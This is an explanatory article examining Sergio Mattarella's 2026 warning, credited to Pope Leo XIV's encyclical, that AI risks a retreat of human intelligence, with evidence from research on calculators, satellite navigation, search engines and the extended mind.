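# Mattarella's warning that AI risks a retreat of human intelligence

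## What did Mattarella say, and on what occasion?

On 26 November 2026, Sergio Mattarella, the President of the Italian Republic, gave a short address at the Pontifical Lateran University in Rome, part of which concerned artificial intelligence (AI). He said that AI opens attractive prospects but also brings a risk that people will retreat from using and developing their own intelligence, just when governing the new tools requires more ability. He credited the warning to Pope Leo XIV and his encyclical (a formal papal teaching letter) *Magnifica humanitas*.

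Mattarella's remark is one sentence long and makes two claims, one about what AI may do to people and one about what it requires of them. He gave no figures in it and named no study, product or company, but researchers have evidence relevant to both claims.

### The ceremony

The university was opening its 2026/2027 academic year, the 254th since its foundation. It dates back to 1773, when Pope Clement XIV entrusted the theology school of the Roman College to the secular clergy, priests who belong to no religious order, and asked that the institution depend on the Pope. Leo XIV recounted this history in *Address of the Holy Father Leo XIV to the Pontifical Lateran University* (2025), when he opened the previous academic year himself. Pius IX set up the four faculties that still exist: theology, philosophy, canon law (the law of the Church) and civil law. John XXIII gave it the title of university,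 and John Paul II called it "the Pope's University". It is small, with about 130 professors and just over 1,000 students, according to CNS's *Be prophetic sign of communion, fraternity, pope tells Lateran University* (2025).

Unlike other pontifical universities, which often carry on a founder's tradition, the Lateran has none to preserve, and Leo described its particular orientation as the teaching of the Pope. An Italian head of state visiting as a guest can be expected to cite the Pope with approval, so some of the deference in Mattarella's sentence is probably courtesy. But not all of it is, because he had criticised AI on his own account before. In Venice in June 2026, for instance, he warned that it could widen the gap between those who have capital, data and advanced skills and those who do not, as AgenSIR's *Intelligenza artificiale* (2026) recorded.

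Cardinal Pietro Parolin, the Vatican's Secretary of State and the Pope's most senior official, gave the inaugural address. Cardinal Baldo Reina, who runs the diocese of Rome on the Pope's behalf and is the university's Grand Chancellor, urged the university to reach the younger generations and to "dream big", a phrase Pope Leo had used to the same university a year earlier. The rector, Archbishop Alfonso Amarante, spoke about peace, which he described as above all a matter of safekeeping. INFOVATICANA's *Parolin pide a las universidades defender la dignidad humana ante la IA* (2026) is the fullest account of the speeches.

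Parolin listed the "pervasive" development of artificial intelligences among the forces that mark the present age, along with the growing interconnection of world events, widening ecological, political and economic imbalances, and a resurgence of thinking inspired by domination and oppression. He argued that these forces endanger human progress and make the hope of a just and lasting peace fragile, and that universities therefore have a duty to supply the intellectual and moral tools for making sense of them. His appeal for creative study that "does not merely collect information" (as translated in Catholic Culture's *Become a reflection of God’s light, Cardinal Parolin tells Pontifical Lateran University*) was closer to Mattarella's theme.

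Leo had made a similar point to the university in 2025, when he warned against the temptation to simplify complex questions in order "to avoid the effort of thinking". He was talking about priests and pastoral work rather than machines.

### What an Italian president can do

Mattarella has been president since 2015. Before that he was a law lecturer, a minister of education and a judge of the Constitutional Court. Members of parliament and regional delegates elect the president to a seven-year term, and they re-elected him in 2022.

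The Italian Constitution makes the president head of state and the representative of national unity, but gives him limited powers. He appoints the prime minister and, on the prime minister's proposal, the other ministers. He can dissolve parliament. He signs laws into force and may send one back with his reasons, but he must sign it if both chambers pass it again. These powers matter most in a crisis. In 2018 Mattarella refused to appoint Paolo Savona, a critic of the euro, as minister of the economy, and the attempt to form that cabinet temporarily collapsed. In ordinary times the prime minister directs government policy. Presidential acts need a minister's countersignature to be valid. A president cannot decide how Italian schools use AI or what rules AI developers must follow.

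Mattarella often speaks at universities. The presidency collected his speeches at academic year openings from 2015 to 2021 in *Interventi del Presidente della Repubblica Sergio Mattarella alle cerimonie di inaugurazione*. Nine days before the Lateran ceremony, he told an audience at the Università Cattolica's opening that young people are not containers to be filled, a line Famiglia Cristiana used in the headline of *La rettrice della Cattolica* (2026). He announced no policy in the Lateran remark, which continued his long habit of commenting publicly on education and culture.

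### The wording

Two Italian news organisations published transcriptions of Mattarella's sentence on AI within about three minutes of each other. Radiocor, the news agency of the financial daily Il Sole 24 Ore, published one in *Mattarella*, and Sky TG24 published the other in *Mattarella* (2026), which includes more of the surrounding speech. In a close paraphrase of the Sky TG24 version, Mattarella said that AI presents prospects that are in many respects "suggestive", and also the risk, which the Pope has denounced with great rigour, of a sort of "arretramento" (pulling back) of intelligence, of the application and development of human intelligence, in the face of new tools. He said that these tools instead require greater ability, preparation and intellectual strength "per governarli" (to govern them).

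The transcriptions differ slightly. Sky TG24 lists intelligence, its application and its development as separate things that pull back. Radiocor printed a phrase that literally means "the application of the development" of human intelligence, which is hard to make sense of, apparently because a comma was lost. Radiocor also includes an extra verb, "ritrarsi" (to shrink back), which repeats the idea of pulling back. In one version the tools "require" greater ability, and in the other they "ask for" it. These differences do not alter the meaning and are to be expected when journalists transcribe a speech as they hear it.

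Mattarella's Italian word "suggestive" is closer to "attractive" or "evocative" than to the English "suggestive". Italians use "suggestivo" to describe a landscape or a piece of music that captivates. He was granting that AI has real appeal, although the word is a little less enthusiastic than "promising".

"Arretramento" comes from the verb "arretrare", to move back, which can describe troops, a glacier or a coastline. Mattarella explained the word with "tirarsi indietro", to back out, as a person might back out of a task. By a retreat of human intelligence, he meant that people would stop applying and developing the intelligence they have. He probably did not mean that they were growing less intelligent, and he made no claim about falling scores on intelligence tests. He also hedged, calling it a risk and "a sort of" retreat. A headline from the news site Quotidiano.net, which the aggregator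 Zazoom reproduced in *Mattarella* (2026), gave a much broader warning, that AI risks the retreat "dell'uomo", of man.

In "governarli", the plural ending "-li" refers to the tools, which Mattarella had described in the preceding passage, as Sky TG24 reported it, as new instruments of knowledge and deeper study. The verb "governare" is broad in Italian and can apply to a country or a ship. Governing AI in this sense covers directing and checking the tools, whether by an ordinary user, a professional who supervises a system's output, or a lawmaker. Radiocor's headline turned the sentence into advice not to shrink back from AI but to strengthen the ability to govern it. Mattarella would very likely agree with that advice, but his sentence only described a danger and a requirement.

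### The other half of the speech

Radiocor called the address a "breve saluto", a brief greeting. Its two main themes were AI and the state of international relations, including war. Mattarella recalled that at the end of the Cold War people had deluded themselves that the time had come for the biblical prophecy of Micah, in which nations beat their swords into ploughshares. But nobody had applied the principles behind that hope solidly enough, he said, and current events raised an alarm that the Pope had sounded several times about the return of a will to dominate, a step back by centuries, and the reintroduction of "barbarism" into international relations. He added that this message deserves to be heard everywhere.

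News outlets led with different themes from the speech. Radiocor and Quotidiano.net led with AI, and Italpress' *Mattarella all'inaugurazione dell'anno accademico della Pontificia Università Lateranense* (2026) also picked out the AI phrase. Sky TG24 led with barbarism and gave AI a sub-heading further down. Faro di Roma also chose barbarism, while the Catholic broadcaster TV2000 and the Vatican's news service named peace, human dignity and AI together, as the headlines collected in Zazoom's *Mattarella e Parolin alla Lateranense Tra i temi pace dignità e IA* (2026) show. Catholic Culture's English report mentioned only the barbarism passage from Mattarella's speech.

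The themes have more in common than the headlines suggest, since Mattarella presented both as movements backwards and credited both warnings to Leo. He had already connected culture with barbarism in February, at the University of Trento. In remarks filmed by Jakhnagiev (2026) for the news agency Agenzia Vista, he spoke of the risk that elements of barbarism might return to relations between states, and he called developing and passing on culture the most precious answer to the world's difficulties. If he is right, society also loses when people stop developing their intelligence. Mattarella did not make this connection explicit at the Lateran, and his sentence about AI makes sense without it.

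### Two claims to test

The sentence makes claims about retreat and about governing, and either could be true without the other. People might still think as hard as ever while AI came to need more skilled supervision than they could give. Or they might think less but find the tools so easy to direct and check that little harm followed. Mattarella's worry depends on both claims being true, because human ability would then shrink as the need for it grew.

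The everyday starting point for such a retreat is cognitive offloading, which means using something outside the head, such as a notebook or an AI model, to do part of a mental task. A shopping list is a harmless example, and the person who writes one may put the freed attention to better use. Offloading alone is therefore weak evidence of a retreat, which depends on what happens to the person's own abilities afterwards.

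Mattarella's pairing of "application" and "development" is useful because it covers two different problems. Somebody who stops applying an ability may suffer skill loss, the weakening of a skill through lack of practice. This might happen to a doctor who has read scans for twenty years and then lets software read them. Failure to acquire a skill happens when a tool does the work that would have taught it. A medical student who relied on the same software from the first day could finish training without having learned to read a scan alone. The doctor might recover the skill with some practice, but the student would have to learn it from the beginning and might not know that anything was missing.

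To detect either problem, researchers have to measure unaided performance, meaning how well a person does a task once the AI is taken away. Results achieved with the tool are a poor guide, because a student who hands in a better essay with AI may have learned more, less or nothing. And if heavy users of AI do worse on a test, the tool may have weakened them, or people who were already struggling may have turned to it for help. A randomised trial deals with this by assigning people to conditions by chance, for example with AI and without it, so that researchers can attribute a difference in outcome to the conditions. The main limitation of trials for testing Mattarella's claim is that many last weeks or months, whereas a retreat of the kind he described could take years to show.

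The claim about governing needs different evidence, which would show whether someone who directs an AI system or checks its work needs more knowledge and judgement than someone who did the work by hand. The answer could well vary with the task. It could also change as the systems improve, since a better system makes fewer mistakes but those that remain may be the hardest to spot. Mattarella named ability, preparation and intellectual strength without ranking them, and schools, universities and employers can provide at least the preparation.

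## Where does the warning come from?

Mattarella credited the warning to Pope Leo XIV, but his sentence leaves unclear how much of it he was crediting. In Radiocor's transcription, he says the Pope "denounced" the risk of a retreat. A later clause, about tools that require greater ability, could be the Pope's point or Mattarella's. Leo had already made very similar claims to both, in writing and in speech. Mattarella had also made versions of both, and the way he joined them was probably his own.

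### The encyclical

*Magnifica humanitas*, Leo XIV's first encyclical, is about protecting the human person in the time of AI. He signed it on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of Leo XIII's *Rerum Novarum*, according to the Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), and the Vatican published it ten days later. *Rerum Novarum* was about the condition of workers during the industrial revolution, and Leo XIV gave it as the main reason he chose his papal name. By signing on its anniversary, he presented AI as a change on the scale of industrialisation.

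The Vatican had already addressed AI in January 2025, when two of its departments under Pope Francis issued *Antiqua et Nova*, a note on AI and human intelligence that covered education, health care, work, social relations and war. According to a commentary that shares the title of the encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, the note laid the ethical groundwork, and the 2026 encyclical changed the scope of the teaching and gave it more authority, since a papal encyclical ranks above a departmental note.

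Presenting the encyclical on 25 May, Leo XIV (2026) recalled the Church's long work for nuclear disarmament. He said that every great technical power can affect people's lives and so needs "adequate moral discernment and public control". Six months later, Mattarella also paired a quality of mind with a form of government, though he used the word "intellectual" rather than "moral".

### What Leo wrote about thinking

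Leo discusses AI and human thought in paragraphs 97 to 106 of the letter and again in paragraphs 139 to 150, where he turns to education and work.

In paragraph 97 he argues that human intelligence must guide innovation, and in paragraph 98 he acknowledges that people's understanding of AI is limited. These claims are in tension because it is hard to guide something one only partly understands. Mattarella's call for more "preparation" is one answer to that difficulty.

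In paragraph 99 Leo distinguishes AI from human intelligence, and in paragraph 100 he warns that ready-made answers can weaken creativity and judgement, which is very close to the retreat Mattarella describes. Suppose a history student asks an AI model whether a medieval chronicle is reliable. The model may give a sound verdict, but the student has not had to compare the chronicle with other sources or find out who paid for it. After enough such exchanges, she may find it harder to judge a chronicle herself and to notice when the model has judged one badly. If Leo is right about judgement, the two halves of Mattarella's sentence are connected, because people need judgement to check the tool that is weakening it.

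By paragraph 106 Leo has turned to control, asking for law, oversight and informed users. Together these cover much the same range as Mattarella's "governarli". Of the three, informed users depend most directly on education, since a law can bind a company even if its customers don't understand AI.

In paragraphs 139 and 140, Leo worries that people may lose the desire to ask questions. Someone could lose that desire and still be able to work through a hard problem. This loss is harder to study than the loss of a skill, because a test of unaided performance supplies the questions, and a person who had stopped asking their own could still do well. Leo responds that education should include teaching when not to use AI, and he cites Plato, whose doubts about writing are an ancient version of the same worry. He devotes paragraphs 143 to 147 to schools and teachers, who would have to do most of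 this teaching.

In paragraph 150, on de-skilling at work, Leo quotes an earlier text, probably *Antiqua et Nova*, which warns that current approaches to AI can de-skill workers, put them under automated surveillance and confine them to rigid, repetitive tasks. On that account, employers largely cause the de-skilling by redesigning jobs to need less skill, and workers have not chosen to think less. Mattarella spoke of people withdrawing of their own accord, which fits a student using a chatbot better than a clerk whose manager has installed one.

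### Leo's other statements

Leo had made parts of this argument before the encyclical. In *Audience of the Holy Father*, an address to researchers from a Vatican foundation and a network of Catholic universities, Leo XIV (2025) said that the changes accompanying AI affect critical thinking, discernment and learning. He asked for particular care over the "intellectual and neurological development" of children and young people. He also warned against confusing access to large amounts of data with the ability to find meaning in it, and said that young people should learn to use these tools "with their own intelligence".

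In the same address, Leo said that young people need to regain confidence in the human ability to guide AI, and that "the paralyzing idea that its development follows an inevitable path" erodes this confidence. So he had already discussed thinking and governing together in December 2025. But in Leo's account, people fail to guide AI because they have stopped believing that they can, whereas Mattarella spoke of the ability itself. Leo called for joint action by politicians, businesses, schools, citizens and religious communities, with a hearing for "even the most humble", while a lack of ability would call for study.

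On 14 May 2026, the day before he signed the encyclical, Leo visited Sapienza, Rome's largest university. He told the students, "We are a desire, not an algorithm" (AsiaNews, *At Rome’s Sapienza University, Leo XIV urged students*, 2026). He also asked for vigilance so that AI, in military and civilian use, does not "relieve human decisions of responsibility" (Catholic World Report, *Pope Leo XIV warns students against the ‘great lie’ fueling youth anxiety*). Responsibility is different from skill. An officer who approves a target proposed by software may be fully able to assess it and still feel that the decision was not really his.

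That week Leo also sent a message to the Bolivian Catholic University for its sixtieth anniversary. In *Education as resistance*, Spadaro (2026) saw the message and the Sapienza visit as an attempt to restore meaning to studying and thinking together, at a time when knowledge risks becoming a tool of domination. If Spadaro is right, Leo's concern with education began well outside AI, and the encyclical applied it to a new case.

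Leo returned to the subject of intelligence on 8 October, seven weeks before Mattarella spoke, at a Mass in St Peter's for the start of the academic year at the pontifical universities, including the Lateran. In the day's reading, from the letter to the Galatians, St Paul scolds his readers for their lack of intelligence. Leo XIV (2026), in *Celebrazione eucaristica per l’inaugurazione dell’Anno Accademico delle Università Pontificie*, treated the scolding as an appeal to intelligence, memory and critical sense, and said that asking questions is an essential part of faith.

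He then contrasted two kinds of memory. He said an algorithm puts data side by side, now faster than people can, while human intelligence remembers lived experiences, with the resonances that only the human soul can feel. Later in the homily he mentioned the effect of new technologies on the human mind and quoted the encyclical's call for "una vera igiene" (a real hygiene) in response. AI was a small part of the homily, which was mostly about study as a service to faith and to other people, and about friendship and the poor.

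### Objections to the Pope's view

Functionalists could object to the difference Leo draws between human and artificial intelligence. They hold that a mind is defined by what it does, whatever it is made of, so a machine that did everything a thinking person does would be thinking. For them, an algorithm's lack of lived experience or a soul would not settle whether it is intelligent. Leo starts from a Christian view of the person and would not accept their premise, and neither side is likely to persuade the other by pointing to what AI models can do.

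The warning does not depend on this dispute, so a reader can reject paragraph 99 and still accept paragraph 100. Even if the functionalists are right and an AI model really does think, a student who copies its answer has not thought about the question herself. If anything, she would be more tempted to copy, because the answers would be better.

A more practical objection to paragraph 100 is that people get more from AI than ready-made answers. A student can ask a model to criticise her draft or set her problems, and a person who hands over routine work may have more time for difficult work. Leo allows for such uses. He told the researchers in December 2025 that AI had opened new horizons for creativity, and a teacher who explains when not to use AI implies that it is fine at other times. The remaining disagreement is about what most people will do when a finished answer is always available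 and nobody is making them work for it. This is a question about behaviour, which experiments can at least partly answer and an encyclical's authority over Catholics cannot.

Such warnings also risk blaming the user. If AI companies design products to deliver finished answers as fast as possible, and employers reward speed, telling people to keep thinking puts the burden on those with the least control. This objection applies more strongly to Mattarella's sentence taken alone, which mentions neither companies nor employers, than to Leo, who also asks for law and oversight and writes about de-skilling at work.

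### What Mattarella took from the Pope

Mattarella adopted Leo's central worry, that people with AI available may stop exercising their own minds, and kept Leo's caution by calling it a risk. His words "application" and "development" summarise several of the encyclical's paragraphs. "Development" covers the passages on schools and the young, while "application" covers the weakening of judgement and could include workers whose skills go unused.

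Mattarella left out most of Leo's other points, including those about teachers, workers, the law and the loss of the desire to ask questions. That is unsurprising in a brief greeting, but it shifts the emphasis. Leo describes a problem that users, schools, employers and lawmakers share, while someone who heard only Mattarella's sentence might conclude that the problem lies in people's own willingness to think.

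It is harder to say whether the link between retreat and governing came from Leo or Mattarella. Leo said that human intelligence must guide innovation, that ready-made answers can weaken judgement, and that control of AI requires informed users. Anyone who accepts these three points can infer that a retreat would leave people less able to govern AI. Mattarella stated the link directly, using "al contrario" (on the contrary) to contrast people's retreat from the tools with the ability the tools require. He also called for "greater" ability, which goes further than saying that human intelligence must stay in charge, because he was claiming that people's existing ability will not be enough.

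### Mattarella's own record

Mattarella probably had the main idea of the retreat before Leo published his version in *Magnifica humanitas*. On 22 September 2025, eight months before the encyclical came out, he opened the Italian school year in Naples with a speech, *Intervento del Presidente della Repubblica Sergio Mattarella alla cerimonia di inaugurazione* (Mattarella, 2025). Prima Pagina News published a passage that appears to come from this speech. In it he warns of flattening and conformity, and says that every boy and girl should be able to build a critical capacity and a structure of knowledge that lets them choose for themselves. He adds that AI is making this challenge even harder, and goes on to mention study, homework, analysis and "il pensiero stesso" (thought itself).

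His speeches in 2026 were more often about power. In Venice on 17 June, he said that the European Union must leap from stating principles to making concrete decisions on AI, as Italpress' *IA, Mattarella "L'UE deve compiere un salto* (2026) reported. He also warned there that a few private actors could cause a new world disorder.

Mattarella returned to AI three times in eight days that September, while an argument about its dangers was in the news. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, had resigned and accused it of playing down the risk to humanity's existence. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, had then called for slower development. Sky TG24's *AI, Mattarella* (2026) reports Amodei's warning that self-improving AI could advance faster than people's ability to understand and control it. Mattarella's later point about governing reflects a similar fear of a gap between the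 tools and the people in charge of them, but he proposed to narrow it by making people more capable rather than by slowing development.

On 14 September Mattarella wrote to Leo for his 71st birthday. He said new technologies open up unheard-of possibilities but risk endangering the central place of the human being and widening existing social and economic inequalities. He also lamented the threat and use of force, pairing technology with war as he would again at the Lateran. He did not mention thinking in this passage.

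The next day he received a delegation from the World Jurist Association, an organisation of lawyers, and the World Law Foundation. Adnkronos' *Intelligenza artificiale, monito di Mattarella* (2026) reported that he told them states must recover the sovereignty they have lost to private actors, and that innovation must stay anchored to human dignity, freedom and fundamental rights. Il Giornale's *Il monito di Mattarella sull'AI* (2026) reported that he also wanted governments and international bodies to regain authority over companies with enormous financial and technological power, and said that the future should not end up in the hands of machines.

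On 21 September, Mattarella opened the new school year in Amatrice, a town in central Italy that an earthquake destroyed in 2016. According to the headline of Zazoom's *L’intelligenza artificiale non sostituirà mai un insegnante* (2026), he said there that AI will never replace a teacher and that learning poems by heart is tiring but useful because it helps people think. An editorial in La Provincia di Como, *Scuola e IA, la relazione e l’umanità che restano* (2026), concluded that AI can be a valuable tool but cannot replace the relationship between teacher and pupil.

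Mattarella's remark about poems is his most concrete on the subject. Anyone with a phone can find a poem in seconds, so memorising one saves no time. On his account, memorising is valuable because of what the effort does to the person. The same reasoning would apply to an essay an AI model could write or a sum it could do, and it explains why he might see a loss when people hand over work that AI does well.

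Mattarella spoke at the Università Cattolica in Milan on 17 November, but it was the rector, Elena Beccalli, who raised AI. According to Famiglia Cristiana, she criticised the power of the large AI companies, said that AI was in the hands of a few, and insisted that education is not a commodity. Her complaint was close to what Mattarella had told the jurists two months earlier. His own remarks in Milan, as il Giornale reported them, were about the young and did not mention AI. He described young people as having an independent critical spirit and deserving trust, and spoke of a time full of novelty and fascination but also of uncertainty.

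Mattarella sounded more hopeful in Milan than he did at the Lateran nine days later, but the two speeches are compatible, because young people may have a critical spirit and still lose the habit of using it.

Most of the Lateran sentence therefore had a precedent in his own speeches. He had praised mental effort in Amatrice, called for control of AI in Venice and when speaking to the jurists, and probably connected AI with thought in Naples. In his earlier remarks on control, responsibility fell on states and the European Union, which lacked authority or resolve. On 26 November he was concerned instead with a lack of ability, preparation and intellectual strength. The tools now required these qualities, which a government cannot acquire by passing a law, and he feared that people were giving up the effort that produces them.

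## Did earlier tools make people think less?

The most common objection to Mattarella's warning is that critics made much the same complaint about writing, calculators and search engines, and people went on thinking, so there seems little reason to believe it about AI. This objection conflates the claim that the earlier tools were worth having with the claim that people lost nothing by using them. Almost nobody would now dispute the first claim, but the second is much less clear.

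### Plato on writing

Leo's reference to Plato is to a passage near the end of the *Phaedrus*, a dialogue from the fourth century BC. Socrates tells a story about Theuth, an Egyptian god who invented writing. Theuth promises Thamus, the ruler of Thebes, that writing will make the Egyptians wiser and improve their memories. Thamus thinks it will do the opposite. He predicts that people who learn to write will become forgetful, "because they will not practice their memory", in Harold Fowler's translation. He says they will rely on marks outside themselves and seem wise without being so. Socrates adds that a text cannot answer questions, since a reader who asks what it means only gets the same words again.

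Thamus was probably right that people who rely on writing practise remembering less. Some people in societies without writing could recite an epic, which few literate people can do today. Nobody measured Greek memories before and after the alphabet, though, so the size of the loss is unknown. Thamus was wrong to leave out the gains. With writing, people can read arguments as old as Plato's account of Thamus, mathematicians can set out proofs too long to hold in the head, and historians can compare two accounts of a battle line by line.

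Socrates' complaint that texts can't answer questions no longer applies, because a reader can question an AI model. Thamus's complaint that writing makes people seem wise without being wise applies more strongly to AI than it did to scrolls, because a student can now hand in an essay that she could not defend in a five-minute conversation.

### Calculators

Researchers have tested calculators in schools far more thoroughly than anyone tested writing, and the fear about calculators mostly turned out to be wrong. *Model for meta-analysis of research in education* (Hembree, 1984) pooled 79 research reports covering pupils from kindergarten to the end of high school. Pupils who used calculators alongside ordinary teaching improved at paper-and-pencil work in every grade except Grade 4, at about nine or ten years old, where sustained use appeared to damage basic skills. *Effects of hand-held calculators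 on precollege students in mathematics classes* (Ellington, 2000) did the same with 53 later studies. In tests without calculators, weaker pupils and average high-school pupils improved at paper-and-pencil work, while calculator use neither helped nor hindered the calculation skills of the rest.

These effects are small. Researchers usually express them in standard deviations, a measure of how widely pupils' scores are spread. *Improving Mathematics in Key Stages Two and Three* (Hodgen, Foster and colleagues, 2018) lists the figures from the published versions of both analyses. When pupils had no calculator in the test, Hembree and Donald Dessart found an average gain of 0.14 standard deviations across 57 studies, but a loss of 0.15 in Grade 4. Ellington found a difference of −0.02 across 14 studies, practically zero. When pupils could use a calculator in the test, Hembree and Dessart found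 a gain of 0.64 and Ellington a gain of 0.32, though the calculator itself accounted for part of each.

The Grade 4 exception suggests that timing matters. Bethany Rittle-Johnson, a psychologist who studied calculators in elementary classes, concluded that children should first learn to work out answers on their own. After that, she says in Vanderbilt University's *Calculator + math skills = A-OK* (2008), a calculator is fine "even for basic multiplication facts". International test data from 2007 fit her advice. At age nine or ten, attainment was lower in countries that allowed unrestricted calculator use than in those that restricted or banned it, but by age thirteen or fourteen it was higher with unrestricted use than with a ban. This is weak evidence on its own because countries differ in many other ways.

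Teaching matters at least as much. In an English project that Hodgen and colleagues describe, primary schools gave pupils calculators throughout but also taught them to break numbers apart in their heads and to decide when a calculator was worth using. In a follow-up study, these pupils were more fluent in arithmetic than a comparison group and used calculators less often.

The calculator is a good precedent for optimists, but schools went on teaching arithmetic alongside it. Many also restricted calculators in the early years, partly because people worried about them. If the worry led to these precautions, the good result is poor evidence that the worry was foolish. The studies also provide little evidence about long-term effects, which matter most for Mattarella's claim. Most tested pupils straight after the teaching, and Ellington found too little data to determine what they retained later.

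### Satellite navigation

Research on satellite navigation gives the warning more support, though the studies are weaker. In *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, Dahmani and Bohbot (2020) assessed how much 50 regular drivers had used GPS over their lives, then had them find their way through virtual environments without it. The heavier users were worse at remembering where things were and how places connected. The researchers retested 13 of the drivers three years later and found a steeper decline among those who had used GPS more in the meantime.

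Thirteen people is a very small sample, and drivers who already had a poor sense of direction may have been more likely to use GPS. Dahmani and Bohbot reported that feeling they had a poor sense of direction was not what led the heavier users to take up GPS. This makes the explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, since people can misjudge their own abilities. A randomised trial lasting several years would settle the question, but it would be hard to persuade one group of drivers to stop navigating with their phones.

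How people use the device may also matter a great deal. Topete, He and colleagues (2024), in *How is GPS used?*, pointed out that researchers had paid little attention to this. A commuter who checks the traffic on a road she knows still navigates for herself, while a tourist who follows every direction does not. A survey that asked only how often people use GPS would count both as regular users.

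If the decline is real, most people would hardly notice it, because their phone is nearly always there and nearly always right. Many would accept the trade even if they understood it beforehand. Navigation may therefore be a case where an ability did retreat and little harm followed, apart from the occasional driver who follows bad directions.

### Search engines and saved files

The best-known study of search engines is *Google Effects on Memory*, which Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Daniel Wegner published in *Science* in 2011. In one of its four experiments, people answered easy or hard trivia questions, then pressed a key to show the colour of words on a screen. After the hard questions they were slower with words such as "Google" than with unrelated words, and the researchers concluded that needing an answer had brought the internet to mind. In other experiments, people who typed trivia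 statements into a computer remembered fewer of them if they expected the computer to save them than if they expected it to erase them. The researchers suggested that people rely on the internet to remember things for them, as one member of a couple relies on the other to remember birthdays.

Later experiments did not reproduce the result about coloured words. A team repeated 21 social science experiments from *Science* and *Nature* and confirmed 13, according to the Center for Open Science's *Do social science research findings published in Nature and Science replicate?* (2018). Sparrow's was among the eight that failed. The repeat had 234 participants, against 46 in the original. Sparrow objected to several details, including the repetition of words and the use of computer terms that dated from 2006. Hesselmann (2020), in *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions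 cause a "Google Stroop effect"*, redesigned the experiment to meet her objections and analysed results from 89 people in Germany. After hard questions, they took an average of 821 milliseconds to respond to internet words and 825 to other words. The data were about five times more likely if the effect did not exist than if it did.

The finding about saved statements has replicated better, and it bears more directly on the warning. Schooler and Storm (2021), in *Saved information is remembered less well than deleted information*, reproduced it in two experiments, but only when a practice round had shown people that saving worked. When the practice round showed that the computer was unreliable, the effect disappeared. People seem to have relied on the computer when they had reason to trust it, and on their own memory otherwise.

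Even this finding is little evidence of a general weakening of memory, because the experiments measured only whether people remembered particular statements. When Sparrow's study appeared, the British Psychological Society noted that it had not involved the internet and that a notebook or a friend might have produced the same result. A later meta-analysis, Gong and Yang's *Google effects on memory* (2024), doesn't help much. It pooled 22 articles with 30,889 participants and found a moderate average effect, but it combined memory tests with measures of self-confidence and brain activity. Individual results ranged from −0.85 to 4.38 standard deviations, so the average hardly describes any one kind of effect.

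One of the studies they included, by Matthew Fisher, Mariel Goddu and Frank Keil in 2015, is more troubling. In it, people who had just searched online for explanations rated their own knowledge more highly, even on unrelated topics. This is close to Thamus's complaint about seeming wise, except that these people had misled themselves.

### What people gain and lose by offloading

These experiments show fairly clearly that people are more likely to offload mental work to a tool when a task is demanding, when the tool looks reliable, or when they doubt their own ability. That doubt may be mistaken. A person may write down a short list she could have remembered, and then never find out that she didn't need to.

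Right after saving one set of material on a computer, people learn the next set better, presumably because they no longer have to keep the first in mind. *Specifying the mechanisms behind benefits of saving-enhanced memory* (2021) confirmed this benefit in three experiments. In the third, people also remembered less of the verbal material they had saved. Whether saving helps on balance therefore depends on which material the person will need without the computer.

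The longer-term harm comes from missing the practice of recalling facts, which strengthens the memory of them. Benjamin Storm, the psychologist who worked with Schooler, told UC Santa Cruz (2018) that people who get used to Google retrieve information from their own memory less often and lose the chance to build "deeper, higher-level learning structures", by which he meant the frameworks that organise separate facts. For example, someone who has learned the dates of twenty battles may begin to see a pattern in a war, which is harder for someone who looks up each date as she needs it.

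Offloading can also lead to more offloading. Storm reports that using the internet to find one piece of information affects people's tendency to rely on it for others. A series of reasonable decisions to look things up would then become a habit, without anyone deciding to stop remembering. Mattarella's word "arretramento" (retreat) fits this gradual change quite well. But the experiments lasted minutes or hours, so nobody can safely predict from them what happens over ten years.

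### The extended mind

The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers would question whether offloading is a loss. In their 1998 paper *The Extended Mind*, they imagined two people who want to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in a notebook that he carries everywhere. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so Otto believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked. They said that a process that would count as thinking if it happened inside the head should also count when part of it happens outside.

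"The Extended Mind" treats only some tools as part of a person's mind. Its example is Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who relies on a notebook. He always has the notebook to hand, trusts it without hesitation, and wrote the entries himself because he had accepted them as true. A library book he consulted once would not qualify.

Clark applied the idea to AI in *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025). He argued that people have always built thinking systems out of brains and tools, and that fears of mental decline rest on the mistaken view that the mind is only what is inside the skull. He pointed to the board game Go, where human players began to make more original moves after AI programs had beaten the best of them. He also accepted that people will need to learn which AI outputs to trust.

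If Clark is right, it seems unfair to test people without their tools. Taking away Otto's notebook to see what he really knows would be like testing Inga after removing part of her brain. The usual objection, from the philosophers Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa, is that a tool can affect a person's thinking without being part of it. Robert Rupert, another philosopher, argues that it is simpler to describe Otto as a man who uses a notebook well. On either view, it still makes sense to ask what Otto can do without the notebook.

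AI models also fit Clark and Chalmers's original conditions for treating a tool as part of the mind badly. Otto chose every entry in his notebook, whereas a model's answer may be new to the person who asked for it. The company that runs the model can change it overnight. An answer that needs checking does not deserve the automatic trust Otto gives his notebook, so a careful user's model would not count as part of her mind.

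The outcome of this argument may not matter for Mattarella's purposes. Even if a person and an AI model form a single thinking system, someone still has to notice when the model's part goes wrong, and they can't do that by asking only the model. So it is still worth measuring how well people think without AI.

### Does the comparison hold?

Earlier tools left much of the thinking to their users. A pupil might be asked for the final price after a shop raises a price of 100 euros by 20 per cent and then cuts it by 20 per cent. With a calculator, the pupil still has to see that the cut applies to the higher price, choose what to multiply, and notice that 960 cannot be the answer. A pupil who photographs the question for an AI model can skip all of this. With a longer piece of work, the model can also frame the problem, write the argument and judge the result.

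This weakens the strongest part of the historical objection. Calculators did little harm partly because they moved pupils' effort up a level, from doing the sum to deciding which sum to do. Optimists expect AI to move people up again. But AI can work at the next level too, and often at the one above that, so people will stay engaged only if they choose to or if somebody requires it. Competition rules require it of Clark's Go players, who study with AI but can't consult a program during a game.

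An AI model can also teach the skill it could replace, whereas a calculator cannot explain long division and a satnav does not teach anybody to read a map. How a pupil uses AI therefore matters more than how they used a calculator.

A defender of the historical objection could still reply that people have long handed over whole intellectual tasks. Ministers have speechwriters, senior lawyers have juniors who draft their arguments, and most of these ministers and lawyers can still think for themselves. But a senior lawyer has usually learned to tell a good draft from a bad one by spending years drafting for somebody else, and her juniors learn the same way. If a model does the drafting, the juniors miss that training.

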